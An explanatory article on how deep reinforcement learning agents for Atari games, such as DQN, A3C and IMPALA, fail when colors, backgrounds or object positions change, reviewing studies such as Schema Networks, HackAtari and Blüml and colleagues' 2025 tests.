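# How Atari-playing agents such as DQN fail when the game or its pixels change slightly

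## How an Atari agent turns pixels into moves, and two ways to test it

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a program that learns to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, from the pixels on the screen and the score. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at the London company DeepMind introduced it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and trained it on seven games. It beat all earlier learning methods on six of them and an expert human player on three. In 2015, DeepMind introduced a larger version and claimed that it achieved "human-level control". DQN and its relatives became standard subjects of research in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect reward.

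It is also well documented that many of these agents lose much of their score when someone moves a paddle, recolors a background, or alters pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Following a single decision from the screen to the joystick helps explain how that can happen.

### From screen to move

The console draws a picture 210 pixels high and 160 wide, in 128 colors, 60 times a second. Researchers run the games in an emulator, usually through a platform called the Arcade Learning Environment, and fixed preprocessing code changes each image before it reaches the neural network. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), which follows DeepMind's setup, the code converts each color image to luminance (one brightness number per pixel), shrinks it to 84 by 84 and rescales the brightness to run from 0 to 1. Two colors of equal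 brightness become identical, so a change of color reaches the network only as a change of brightness. Because 210 rows become 84, a paddle that moves up two or three pixels on the screen moves about one pixel in the network's input.

The code then stacks the latest four images. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Pong and Breakout to explain why a single frame isn't enough. It shows the ball's position but not its direction, while several frames together let the network infer movement. Four images of 84 by 84 pixels make 28,224 numbers, which are the network's only input. It gets no list of objects, no rules, and no labels showing which bright pixels are the ball and which are the paddle.

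Convolutional layers process the numbers first. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that slides over the image and produces a high output wherever the patch beneath it matches some pattern, such as a bright edge. The 2013 network had 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels in its first layer and 32 filters of 4 by 4 in its second; the 2015 version had three convolutional layers. The outputs of the last convolutional layer feed a fully connected layer, in which each unit has a separate weight for every position on the filters' maps. A filter responds to a paddle in much the same way wherever the paddle is, but the fully connected layer may respond differently at different positions. If the paddle stayed in one row throughout training, training never adjusted the weights for the other rows to respond to a paddle there.

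The network outputs a Q-value for each action the game allows (between 4 and 18 actions in the 2013 experiments). A Q-value is the network's estimate of the total future reward from taking that action now, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. Suppose a game has three moves, and the network outputs 0.81 for left, 0.79 for right and 0.35 for staying put. The agent goes left, just as it would if the other two values were close to zero. But the action gap, the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values, is only 0.02, and any change in the input that raises the value for right above the value for left makes the agent go right instead.

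The emulator typically repeats the chosen action for four frames before the cycle starts again, so the agent chooses an action about 15 times per second of game time. A trained agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn its input into an action.

### How the values come from reward

Before training, the weights are random and the Q-values mean nothing. The agent plays anyway, at first with random moves and later with mostly its own. It stores each step (the stacked screens, the action, the reward and the next screens) in a replay memory, which in 2013 held the latest million frames. Training draws random batches from this memory and adjusts the weights so that the Q-value of each stored action moves toward a target:

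target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward that followed the action, s′ is the next stack of screens, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each update uses the estimate for the next moment, so over many updates the reward for breaking a brick raises the estimated value of the earlier paddle movement that made it possible. DQN also clips rewards during training, so any gain in score counts as +1 and any loss as −1, whatever its size. The updates correct errors on screens that turn up in training, and the network's responses to other screens are a by-product of those corrections.

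Four other training methods recur in the experiments on Atari agents. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which does not use Q-values. Its network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the reward to expect from the current screen, and training makes an action more probable when it turns out better than that estimate. A3C runs several copies of the game in parallel, which provides varied experience without a replay memory. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) also trains action probabilities directly, but limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO (proximal policy optimization) restrains updates in a similar way with less computation, by clipping the training objective so that a large change in the policy brings no extra gain. In IMPALA (Espeholt, Soyer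 and colleagues, 2018), many actors send their experience to a central learner, which corrects for the actors' slightly outdated copies of the policy.

Huang and colleagues gave their A3C and TRPO policies the same input and network architecture as DQN, up to the last layer. Any difference in how well the agents withstand a disturbance therefore has to come from the training or the form of the output.

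### What a score on the training game leaves open

Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, summarized the "human-level control" result for a general audience. DQN outperformed earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of 49 games, and in more than half of the games it reached over 75% of the level of a professional human tester. The percentage places random play at 0 and the tester at 100:

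100 × (DQN score − random score) / (human score − random score)

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, the agent dug a tunnel through one end of the wall, which let the ball bounce around behind the bricks. This looks like strategy, and people can easily take it as evidence that the agent understood the game.

However, all of these scores came from the games on which the agent had trained, as is usual for Atari. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this convention with supervised learning, where systems are tested on examples they did not train on. A standard training run lasts 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*). In the original version of the platform, every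 play of a game began from the same state, and the same actions always led to the same outcome.

Under such conditions an agent can score well without looking at the screen. Machado and colleagues showed this with an algorithm called the Brute, which searches for a good sequence of actions and repeats it. After 50 million frames the Brute averaged 6,909 points in Asterix against DQN's 3,501, and 1,432 in Space Invaders against 673, though DQN beat it in the other three games they tried. They then introduced "sticky actions", which make the emulator repeat the previous action with probability 0.25 at each step instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's averages fell to 308 points in Asterix and 148 in Space Invaders, while DQN's changed little, to 3,123 and 687.

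So DQN's play depends on the screen, not on a memorized list of moves. But sticky actions disturb only the execution of moves. The paddle, the colors and the rules stay as they were in training, so an agent could respond well to every screen its own game is likely to produce without having anything a person would recognize as the skill of returning a ball. The 2015 claim left open whether DQN had learned such a skill or a large collection of responses that fit one set of screens.

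To answer it, researchers use a zero-shot test, running the trained agent on an altered version of the game with no further training. The agent has overfitted if training improved its play on the original game but did not improve, or even worsened, its play on close variants. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many training levels an agent needs to avoid overfitting in CoinRun, a platform game they designed that can generate unlimited new levels. The agents they trained with PPO, which had DQN's type of network, overfitted substantially on fewer than 4,000 levels and still noticeably on 16,000. CoinRun is not an Atari game, so these figures do not transfer directly, but the usual Atari agent trains on a single version of a single game.

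An agent's score may drop on an altered game simply because the new version is harder, for people as well as machines. To account for this, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, train a second agent from scratch on each variant, which gives a rough idea of what a DQN can score there. A small drop can also be misleading because, as Kirk and colleagues observe, an agent that plays at random in both versions shows no gap.

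Overfitting often comes from a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what the task depends on. In Breakout, for example, the paddle always slides along the same row, so an agent could predict the ball's arrival equally well from its distance to the bottom of the screen or its distance to the paddle. Only the distance to the paddle determines whether the ball bounces. An agent that relied on the other distance would lose no points in the original game, so its score there could not reveal the shortcut. Revealing it requires changing the game so that the two distances give different predictions. In 2017, researchers began to try this on Breakout agents by shifting the paddle or adding a wall.

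### Altered games and perturbed inputs

There is a second way to disturb an Atari agent, and the literature sometimes files both under "robustness", which blurs what each can establish.

In an altered game, the experimenter changes the game's appearance, the positions of its objects, its rules or its opponents. A human player would get the changed version too. The right move may also change, since a paddle that sits higher has to be in place sooner. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the agent's input, which an attacker computes to make the agent choose badly. The attacker inserts it after the emulator has drawn the screen and before the input reaches the network, so the game and the right move stay the same. Huang and colleagues computed such perturbations from the network's own gradients, and some were so small that they vanished on conversion back to ordinary 8-bit pixel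 values.

The two tests also differ in how the change is chosen. Someone who recolors a background picks a change that wouldn't bother a human player, then watches what the agent does. An attacker searches within a set limit for the change that most harms this particular network's play. Recolored games are a borderline case, because only the picture changes and the ball and bricks behave as before. They count as altered games here because the new picture is on the screen for any player to see and nobody computed it to do harm.

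Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) make the distinction more exact in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They divide each step of play into parts that can change separately, including the starting state, how a state becomes an observation, the rules by which one state follows another, and the reward. A perturbation changes only the observation, while a moved object or a faster opponent changes the state or the rules. A recolored game would also count in their taxonomy as a change of observation, which is one reason not to treat altered games as a single class. In published benchmarks and their own small grid-world experiments, they found that the ranking of methods depended on which part had changed, and that no method was best everywhere. Their own experiments let agents keep learning after the change, so they are only indirect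 evidence about zero-shot tests on Atari.

Regardless of those experiments, immunity to pixel perturbations doesn't show that an agent's skill will carry over to a changed game. An agent that plays a fixed sequence of moves doesn't use the pixels, so perturbing them can't hurt it, but it will fail when the ball starts from somewhere else.

The converse is well known in image recognition, where networks that correctly label photographs they were not trained on will mislabel the same photographs after a tiny computed change. An Atari agent could likewise play well with the paddle at any height and still fail when an attacker changes its input pixels slightly. Training on many versions of the game would not necessarily prepare the network for this, because an attacker can change the 28,224 inputs in combinations that no version of the game would produce.

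Failure on an altered game is evidence about which features of the game the policy depends on, while failure after small changes to the pixels is evidence about how sharply the network's outputs change near screens on which it plays well. Both failures could have the same cause in a particular agent, for instance if its choices depend on a few irrelevant pixels, but showing this would require running both tests on the same trained network.

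## Breakout with a shifted paddle or an added wall

One of these tests came from the AI company Vicarious. For *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) wrote their own version of Breakout so that they could alter it, and used it to compare A3C with their method, the Schema Network. They did not test DQN. According to the notes to the code Vicarious released, *Breakout Environments from Schema Network ICML '17 Paper*, the player gains points when the ball hits a brick and loses points when it drops below the paddle. A bad player can therefore finish with a negative score, which can't happen in Atari's Breakout.

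### Five altered games

In the offset-paddle game, the paddle sits a few pixels higher than in the original game. A player who understands that the paddle returns the ball would play as usual but get into position slightly sooner. The middle-wall game adds a wall in the middle of the screen that the ball bounces off, so the player has to aim around it to reach the bricks.

In random target, hitting any brick destroys the whole group, which then reappears somewhere else, so a sensible player looks for its new position and aims there. Juggling has no bricks. The game launches three balls so that a perfect player could keep them all in play, and the best possible score is zero. The player should go to the lowest falling ball first, because it would be lost next.

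The half negative bricks test had its own training game, a variant of a smaller Breakout called Mini Breakout. Hitting a brick gave a reward of +1 for six of the colors and −1 for the other two, and the bricks were arranged randomly. In the test, all the positive bricks were on one half of the wall and all the negative ones on the other. A player who had learned what the colors meant would aim for the positive half, though hitting a few negative bricks is unavoidable. A3C received the image in color here, so it could tell the bricks apart.

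For the first four variants, Kansky and colleagues trained A3C on 200,000 frames of the standard game. One version of the agent saw only the image. The other also received 34 channels marking the shape each pixel belonged to and the positions of the parts of the paddle. The Schema Networks trained on 100,000 frames of Mini Breakout, so the standard game was new to them too. The table gives the average score per episode ± the standard deviation.

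| Game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.33 ± 6.17 |
| Offset paddle | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
| Middle wall | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
| Random target | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Juggling | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |
| Half negative bricks | −3.80 ± 7.55 | 1.55 ± 6.41 | 5.77 ± 4.30 |

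With the raised paddle, the image-only agent scored close to zero, while the Schema Network did better than on the standard game, perhaps because the ball's shorter round trip allowed more hits in an episode, which lasted at most 2,500 frames. In juggling, the Schema Network was nearly perfect. The object channels helped A3C with the raised paddle and in juggling, but made almost no difference in random target and did not help with the middle wall. Vicarious described the overall gain from these channels as minor in its blog post about the study, *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017).

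Kansky and colleagues also tested the Progressive Network, an agent built for transfer. It freezes a trained A3C network and connects a fresh copy to it for each new task. After 100,000 frames of ordinary Breakout, it needed much of another 45,000 frames to learn the middle-wall game. The Schema Network played that game well from the start and learned nothing more from the extra frames.

### How a Schema Network finds its moves

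A3C learns which action to take on each screen, whereas a Schema Network learns to predict what will happen next and uses those predictions to choose its moves as it plays.

Its input is a list of entities. In the Breakout experiments, every pixel of every object was a separate entity with 53 yes-or-no attributes: 21 for parts of bricks, 30 for parts of the paddle, one for walls and one for the ball. Exactly one of these was "yes" for each pixel. Further yes-or-no variables gave the entity's position.

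The network's knowledge consists of rules called schemas. Each has a list of conditions, all of which must hold, and one prediction about the next frame. One of Vicarious's examples is that the paddle moves left if the player chooses "left" and the space to the left of the paddle is empty. Other schemas predict rewards. Several schemas may predict the same thing, in which case any one of them is enough, and an object stays where it is if no schema moves it:

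schema = condition 1 AND condition 2 AND … AND action (if the rule needs one)

position in the next frame = schema 1 OR schema 2 OR … OR no predicted change

A schema's conditions refer to an entity and its neighbors within a fixed radius. They describe relative positions, so the program can apply the same schema anywhere on the screen.

To learn schemas, the program records every entity at every time step, together with its neighbors and what became of it in the next frame. It then looks for rules that predict these outcomes with few errors and few conditions:

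minimize (share of wrong predictions) + C × (number of conditions in all rules)

The constant C sets how much accuracy the program will give up for simplicity. Finding the best set of rules exactly is infeasible except in tiny games, so the program adds one rule at a time. It picks an event that its current rules don't predict, such as a ball turning upward at the paddle, and searches for conditions that cover this event and as many others as possible without ever predicting an event that didn't happen. Then it removes every unnecessary condition from the rule and moves on to another unexplained event. Schema Networks learned this way, for example, that it doesn't matter which part of a brick the ball hits. While gathering data, the agent plays by the rules it has so far, with an occasional random move.

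The program plans by working backward from a reward. It first lays out copies of the schemas over a window of future frames, and a quick forward pass marks the rewards that might be within reach. It then traces the earliest one back to the moves it requires. Suppose the reward comes from the ball hitting a brick. The ball will hit the brick if it leaves the paddle on a certain path, which requires the paddle to be under the ball at a certain moment, which in turn requires a certain number of moves to the left starting now. If a chain is impossible, for instance because it needs the paddle in two places at once, the program tries another chain or the next reward. It also looks for a plan that avoids as many predicted losses as possible. Then it carries out the moves and plans again.

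Raising the paddle leaves all of these rules valid. The bounce rule requires the ball to be next to the paddle but doesn't specify a row, so it now applies a few rows higher. The predicted bounce comes a few frames earlier, and the backward search finds a plan that gets the paddle there in time. The added wall's pixels have the same "wall" attribute as the screen's edges, so the rebound rules already cover them. Averaged screenshots from the middle-wall game show that the Schema Network kept the ball clear of the wall most of the time.

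A3C has no such rules to apply to the new layout. The object channels give it the paddle's position, but it may still have learned a shortcut, timing the ball by its distance from the bottom of the screen.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

That explanation is plausible, but the scores support it less than they appear to, because A3C trained for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the usual 200 million. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that A3C reached a perfect score on the original Atari Breakout within 30 million frames, 150 times as many. In *ToyBox* (2018), Foley, Tosch and colleagues trained PPO on a close copy of Breakout in which a full game is worth 864 points. Their agent averaged 407 points after 10 million steps and 777 after 50 million, so it was still improving long after the point where Vicarious stopped training.

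An agent with too little training can fail even at the unaltered game. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that PPO lost ordinary Pong 21–0 after 100,000 steps, slightly worse than random play, but won by an average of 17 points after 20 million. If the 100,000-step agent had been tested on an altered Pong, it would have failed there too, because of its short training rather than the alteration.

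Vicarious' Breakout was simpler than Atari's, however, and may have needed less training. Kansky and colleagues say that 200,000 frames were enough for both methods to converge in the negative-brick experiment. Vicarious also says in its blog post that its A3C agent reached "expert scores" on the standard game, but gives no figure.

Kansky and colleagues did not report A3C's score on the standard game because A3C had trained on it, so the score would not have been zero-shot. Without that score, we can't tell how much A3C's performance dropped. The agent with object channels averaged 11.10 with the raised paddle, which would be almost complete transfer if it averaged 12 on the standard game, but a loss of more than two-thirds if it averaged 36. They also gave no Breakout score for random play, so it is unclear how far above chance 0.60 is.

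The blog post does give both baselines for a second game, a homemade Space Invaders with a maximum score of 50. A3C averaged 44.2 on the original and 34.5 when the bunkers were 3% higher, against −8.65 and −9.19 for random play. It therefore kept about 83% of its lead over random play, a real but moderate loss. The Schema Network went from 46.5 to 45.4. In another variant, with a single alien, random play (7.45) beat A3C (6.94), so that variant is a poor test of skill.

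The spread of the Breakout scores is also hard to interpret. For the first four variants, Kansky and colleagues averaged all five Schema Network runs but only the best two of five A3C runs. This selection favors A3C, so it can't have created the gap. But each A3C figure rests on only two trained networks, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the deviations are between runs or between episodes. An average of 0.60 with a deviation of 20.05 could come from two agents that both played erratically, or from one that coped with the raised paddle and one that failed.

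Kansky and colleagues write that the Schema Network beat A3C by more than one standard deviation in each of the first four variants. In juggling, the gap barely exceeds the deviation (17.41 against 17.39). With negative bricks, the gap to the A3C agent with object channels is only 4.22, less than either method's deviation. A gap smaller than the deviation can still be real if there were enough test episodes, but the paper doesn't give their number. Awkwardly for the study, its narrowest gap comes from the only experiment in which both methods had trained to convergence on the same game.

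The Schema Network was also given the objects in each image, since the experiments left out the vision system that would find them. Giving A3C the same object labels made the inputs roughly equal, but only the Schema Network had rules that apply at any position and a planner to use them. The comparison can't show whether the rules or the planner mattered more.

The game also had no randomness. The 2017 learning method requires this because it can't handle data in which the same situation has two different outcomes. The sticky actions that Machado and colleagues introduced would produce such data. Vicarious argued that randomness was irrelevant to its tests, because randomness is meant to catch agents that memorize moves, and Schema Networks don't. That is a fair argument for the Schema Network, but A3C might have learned a less brittle policy in a less predictable game.

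The Schema Network's scores show that the rules of ordinary Breakout, once learned in a suitable form, are enough to play the altered games well, so harder games can't fully explain A3C's low scores. Labeling the objects also doesn't seem to be enough to make A3C play like a Schema Network. The size of A3C's drop in score remains unknown. The study can't support the blog post's broader claim that deep reinforcement learning agents learn no reusable concepts, because it tested only A3C and an extension of it, both briefly trained, on homemade games.

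### Later attempts to extend it

Other researchers have mostly cited the result as a success for Schema Networks. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) took it as proof that agents with the right representation can extrapolate to situations they could never have met in training. They added that nobody had yet shown this for deep agents that learn from pixels.

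Some later tests addressed the concern about short training. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) found in *Toybox* that a PPO agent trained for 50 million steps usually handled new ball angles but did not aim the ball at nearly finished tunnels. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) measured zero-shot transfer among the variants built into the Breakout cartridge, which no experimenter had designed to make an agent fail. Neither study repeated Vicarious' comparison.

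The closest successor to the 2017 method is the Delta Schema Network, which Gorodetskiy, Shlychkova and Panov (2020) presented in *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Its rules predict only changes, with one set for attributes that will appear in the next frame and another for those that will vanish. The learning procedure is nearly the same, but the planner is new. It traces a reward back through the rules while allowing only one action per time step, and when two parts of a plan call for different actions at the same step, it replans the conflicting parts. This also helps when the program has learned a false rule, such as that an event depends on an action when the two merely coincided in training, because the planner looks for a way around it.

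Gorodetskiy and colleagues trained the network on Breakout with one ball and then tested it with two, without further training. Over five runs it scored about as well as before. In some episodes, even with one ball, it failed to clear the wall because, after it broke through to the top, the next reward was too far in the future for the planner to find. As in Vicarious's work, the researchers supplied the type of object at each pixel, and the game had no randomness. They compared the network with DQN only on learning speed, using a single DQN run. They didn't test DQN with two balls, and they didn't try the raised paddle or any other 2017 variant. Their result supports the claim that schemas transfer, but it isn't evidence about whether deep agents fail to transfer.

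Later agents still use the general approach of Schema Networks. In *RoleWorld*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe Schema Networks as one of the forerunners of their rule-learning agent, which plays a survival game through text. Piriyakulkij and colleagues apply PoE-World to Atari games and call Schema Networks "conceptually related" to it. A language model writes hundreds of small programs, each of which predicts one aspect of the game, and PoE-World weights the programs by how well they fit what the agent has seen.

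On Pong, Piriyakulkij and colleagues' agent lost by an average of 12.33 points. It did only slightly worse on a version with three balls and three opponents, losing by 13.67, but it played poorly on both. In Montezuma's Revenge, where PPO scored nothing even after 20 million steps, the agent reached the first key in about half of its attempts on both the original map and a rearranged one. It worked from a list of detected objects instead of raw pixels, and the researchers had to correct the existing detection program by hand for each game. The agent could also practice for up to 3,000 steps before they scored it.

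## Changed colors, backgrounds and object positions

The raised paddle and the middle wall in Vicarious's tests changed which moves were right. Repainting the paddle or drawing lines behind the bricks leaves the right moves the same, so any loss of score must come from how the network processes the picture.

### From color to brightness

Only an image's luminance reaches the network. The usual formula for it weights the three color channels roughly by how sensitive the human eye is to them:

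luminance = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

A muted red paddle with red, green and blue values of 200, 72 and 72, on a scale from 0 to 255, has a luminance of 59.8 + 42.3 + 8.2 = 110.3, or 0.43 once the code has rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. If the paddle is repainted green (0, 188, 0), its luminance is 110.4, also 0.43 after rescaling, so the network receives the same input even though a person would easily tell the two colors apart. Repainting it pure red (255, 0, 0) looks like a smaller change to a person, but it lowers the luminance to 76.2, or 0.30, which makes the paddle almost a third darker in the network's input.

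Changing the paddle from muted red to pure red can be enough to stop some of the network's filters from responding to it. A convolutional filter multiplies each brightness value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs zero if the total is negative. Suppose a filter's weights on the paddle add up to 5, its constant is −1.8, and the background is black and contributes nothing. The muted red paddle has a brightness of 0.43, which gives 5 × 0.43 − 1.8 = 0.35. The pure red one has a brightness of 0.30, which gives 5 × 0.30 − 1.8 = −0.3, so the filter outputs zero, as it does where there is no paddle.

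A filter with a constant of −0.5 would respond to both paddles, but nothing in training favors that filter over the other. The paddle has a brightness of 0.43 on every training screen, where both filters can work equally well. Which one an agent learns depends on chance factors such as its random starting weights.

### Lines and rectangles behind the bricks

In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2019) tested A3C on Breakout with altered backgrounds. They trained the agent until it scored over 400 points on the original game, which avoids the main weakness of Vicarious' comparison.

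Four variants of the game each add something to the screen. One has a brick-sized rectangle at a fixed place in the background. Another has a square that jumps between three positions every 1,000 steps. A third has green lines across the background, and the fourth has diagonal lines on the background's left side. The trained agent never scored more than 3 points on any of them, and random play earns one or two.

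The standard remedy in deep learning is fine-tuning, or continuing to train the old network on the new task. Gamrian and Goldberg tried several versions, freezing some layers and retraining others or resetting them to random values, and trained each for 60 million frames. At best, fine-tuning took as long as training a new network from scratch. In the game with the added rectangle, starting from the old weights hindered learning. New networks reliably passed 300 points, while the fine-tuned ones struggled to pass 200 and varied widely between runs.

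Their own remedy leaves the agent alone and changes the picture. A second program translates each screen of the altered game into a screen of the original, and the agent then plays as if nothing had happened. The translator is a generative adversarial network: one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Since nobody has matching pairs of screens from the two games, the program learns from two unsorted piles. It trains translators in both directions and penalizes them if a screen that goes to the other game and back comes out different:

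original-to-altered(altered-to-original(screen)) ≈ screen

Gamrian and Goldberg used an agent that had reached 302 points after 43 million frames. It scored 3, 0, 2 and 0 on the four variants without translation, and 362, 300, 300 and 338 with it. The translations were far from perfect, with some bricks, and occasionally the ball, smudged or missing.

These scores show that the agent could still play all four Breakout variants once it received a familiar picture, so the failure was in how it processed the new one. They are weaker evidence that the remedy is reliable, because each comes from a single test game, and Gamrian and Goldberg chose among versions of the translator by the agent's score with each. The method also needs about 100,000 frames from the altered game, so it can't help an agent the first time it encounters the change.

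Translation worked less well on Road Fighter, a Nintendo racing game whose levels differ mainly in scenery and road width. An agent trained to score over 10,000 on the first level scored 0 on each of the other three. With translation, it scored 5,350, 5,350 and 2,050, partly because the translator colored the colorful bonus cars red, like ordinary traffic, so the agent avoided them and lost 1,000 points each time.

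### Editing the console's memory

Gamrian and Goldberg drew their changes onto the image. Changing an Atari game itself is harder because the source code is proprietary. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for source code by editing the console's working memory while the game runs. The memory has only 128 cells, each holding a number, and earlier researchers had worked out what many of these numbers represent.

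In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a ten-lane road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colors of the cars. HackAtari sets all ten cells to 0, so the game draws every car in black. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in both cell 21 and cell 50, but the game overwrites cell 50 at the next step, so only an edit to cell 21 has any effect. HackAtari repeats some edits at every step and makes others only once, when a new game starts.

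HackAtari began with 50 variants of 16 games and had more than 224 variants of over 33 games by 2025. For example, its documentation lists black, white, red, blue and green as colors for either fighter in Boxing. Other variants change the rules or the opponents. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses HackAtari variants to test agents trained on 13 Atari games. *JAXtari* (2026) presents a newer Atari platform designed for faster simulation and easier editing.

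Delfosse and colleagues tested PPO agents on the one-color cars after 10 million frames of training on the original game. The agents' average fell from 31.4 crossings to 24.6. PPO agents trained on the one-color cars from the start reached 32.7, so the new version was no harder to learn. The original agents lost points because they had trained on cars of different colors.

### Scores with new colors and moved objects

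Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran a much larger test on 17 games. They took most of their agents, including DQN and IMPALA, from public collections and trained PPO themselves. The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games, with sticky actions. Each then played 30 episodes of every version, ten for each of three random seeds, without further training. The scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results so that a few extreme scores don't distort them.

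The table shows their results for changes in color, background and object position. The last column gives the score of random play on the altered game.

| Game and change | DQN, original | DQN, altered | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, altered | Random, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 | 4 | 303 | 76 | 1 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 123 | 144 | 303 | 247 | 1 |
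| Boxing, player red | 92 | −2 | 94 | −3 | 1 |
| Boxing, fighters' positions swapped | 92 | 47 | 94 | 94 | 1 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 27 | 10 | 33 | 28 | 0 |
| River Raid, new colors | 14,030 | 439 | 17,421 | 721 | 1,476 |
| Fishing Derby, fish swapped between sides | 32 | −90 | 34 | 27 | not reported |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 1 pixel | 4,173 | 1,314 | 11,514 | 10,415 | 118 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 | 475 | 11,514 | 8,252 | 126 |
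| Star Gunner, mountains removed | 59,269 | 50,838 | 166,881 | 171,169 | 656 |

When the paddle and ball were red, DQN played Breakout hardly better than at random. In Boxing, where it had beaten the computer's fighter by 92 points, it narrowly lost once its own fighter was red. In River Raid, where the player flies a jet along a river, the color change made DQN and the four other agents in that test, including IMPALA and PPO, do much worse than random play. An agent that failed to recognize anything would be expected to score about the same as random play, so these policies must have responded to the new colors with harmful moves.

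These results don't mean that the recolored games are harder. Blüml and colleagues also tested PPO agents that received a binary mask, an image that shows where the objects are but not their color. These agents scored 7,958 on the original River Raid and 7,850 with the new colors. In Breakout, their score went from 259 to 256 with the red paddle and ball.

The shields in Space Invaders are blocks that protect the player's cannon from the aliens' shots. Moving them by one pixel, which is hard for a person to notice and comes to about half a pixel in the network's input, cut DQN's score by more than two-thirds. The evidence for this drop is thin, because the 95% confidence interval for the original score runs from 2,305 to 7,020 and the one for the altered game ends at 2,302, just below that range. PPO and i-DQN, a DQN variant that learns a sequence of value functions together, scored slightly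 higher after the one-pixel move. The three-pixel result is much clearer, with an interval of 322 to 684 for DQN. Brightness doesn't fully explain the drop, because the agents with binary masks also fell, from 826 to 589.

IMPALA's score fell from 11,514 to 8,252 when the shields moved three pixels, but the intervals for the two versions overlap so widely that the change may have had no effect. IMPALA also lost little in Fishing Derby, where swapping the fish between the player's side and the opponent's brought DQN's score close to the lowest possible. But it did no better than DQN in the recolored Boxing, and its Breakout score fell by three-quarters when the paddle and ball were red.

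The paper is also unclear about its three seeds, describing them in one place as seeds for the test games and in another as three separately trained agents. If they are only test seeds, the intervals show how much one network's results vary from game to game, and another DQN trained in the same way might fail on different variants.

### Harmful and harmless changes

Some changes did DQN little or no harm. Its score fell only about 14% when the mountains disappeared from Star Gunner, a shooting game, and didn't fall at all when every brick in Breakout turned red. DQN's choices probably depend on the paddle and the ball, and very little on the bricks' color or the scenery.

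Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, checked this kind of explanation directly. They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four methods: DQN, its variant QR-DQN, PPO, and A2C, a version of A3C whose parallel copies update in step. They then estimated how much each object contributed to a network's output using layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output backward and divides it among the input pixels. By the end of training, bricks accounted for about 60% of the total in DQN and QR-DQN but about 20% in A2C and PPO.

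When Beylier and colleagues changed the color of the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all of their performance, while A2C and PPO played as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels, did not measurably affect any agent. So the number of changed pixels matters much less than whether the policy uses them. The researchers attribute part of the difference between the methods to the replay memory that DQN and QR-DQN learn from.

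This fits the general explanation but contradicts the DQN result from HackAtari, where red bricks did not hurt the agent's score. The choice of colors may explain the difference, because repainting the bricks in a shade about as bright as the old one would barely alter the input, but Blüml and colleagues name their colors without giving the values. The agents also came from different training runs. Even within the HackAtari study, PPO scored 413 with red bricks and 391 without, while i-DQN dropped from 259 to 103. Removing the mountains in Star Gunner lowered i-DQN's score from 55,411 to 9,726 but had little effect on DQN's. A change that looks irrelevant to a person can therefore be harmless to one agent and severely hurt another that plays the original game about equally well.

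How much an object varies during training may also matter, though it doesn't explain every result. Bricks disappear as a game of Breakout goes on, so an agent has to cope with many arrangements of them, while the paddle and ball never change color. That would explain why A3C still scored 300 or more on translated screens with smudged and missing bricks. But the shields in Space Invaders also change during a game, as they crumble under fire, and DQN still lost most of its score when they moved.

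It is unclear why IMPALA did better. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its correction for outdated experience, its many parallel actors and its smoother updates may help. IMPALA also has a more complex network than DQN, and they didn't test these differences separately. PPO could have served as a partial control, but the paper's main text describes it as using DQN's type of network, while the appendix describes it as using IMPALA's.

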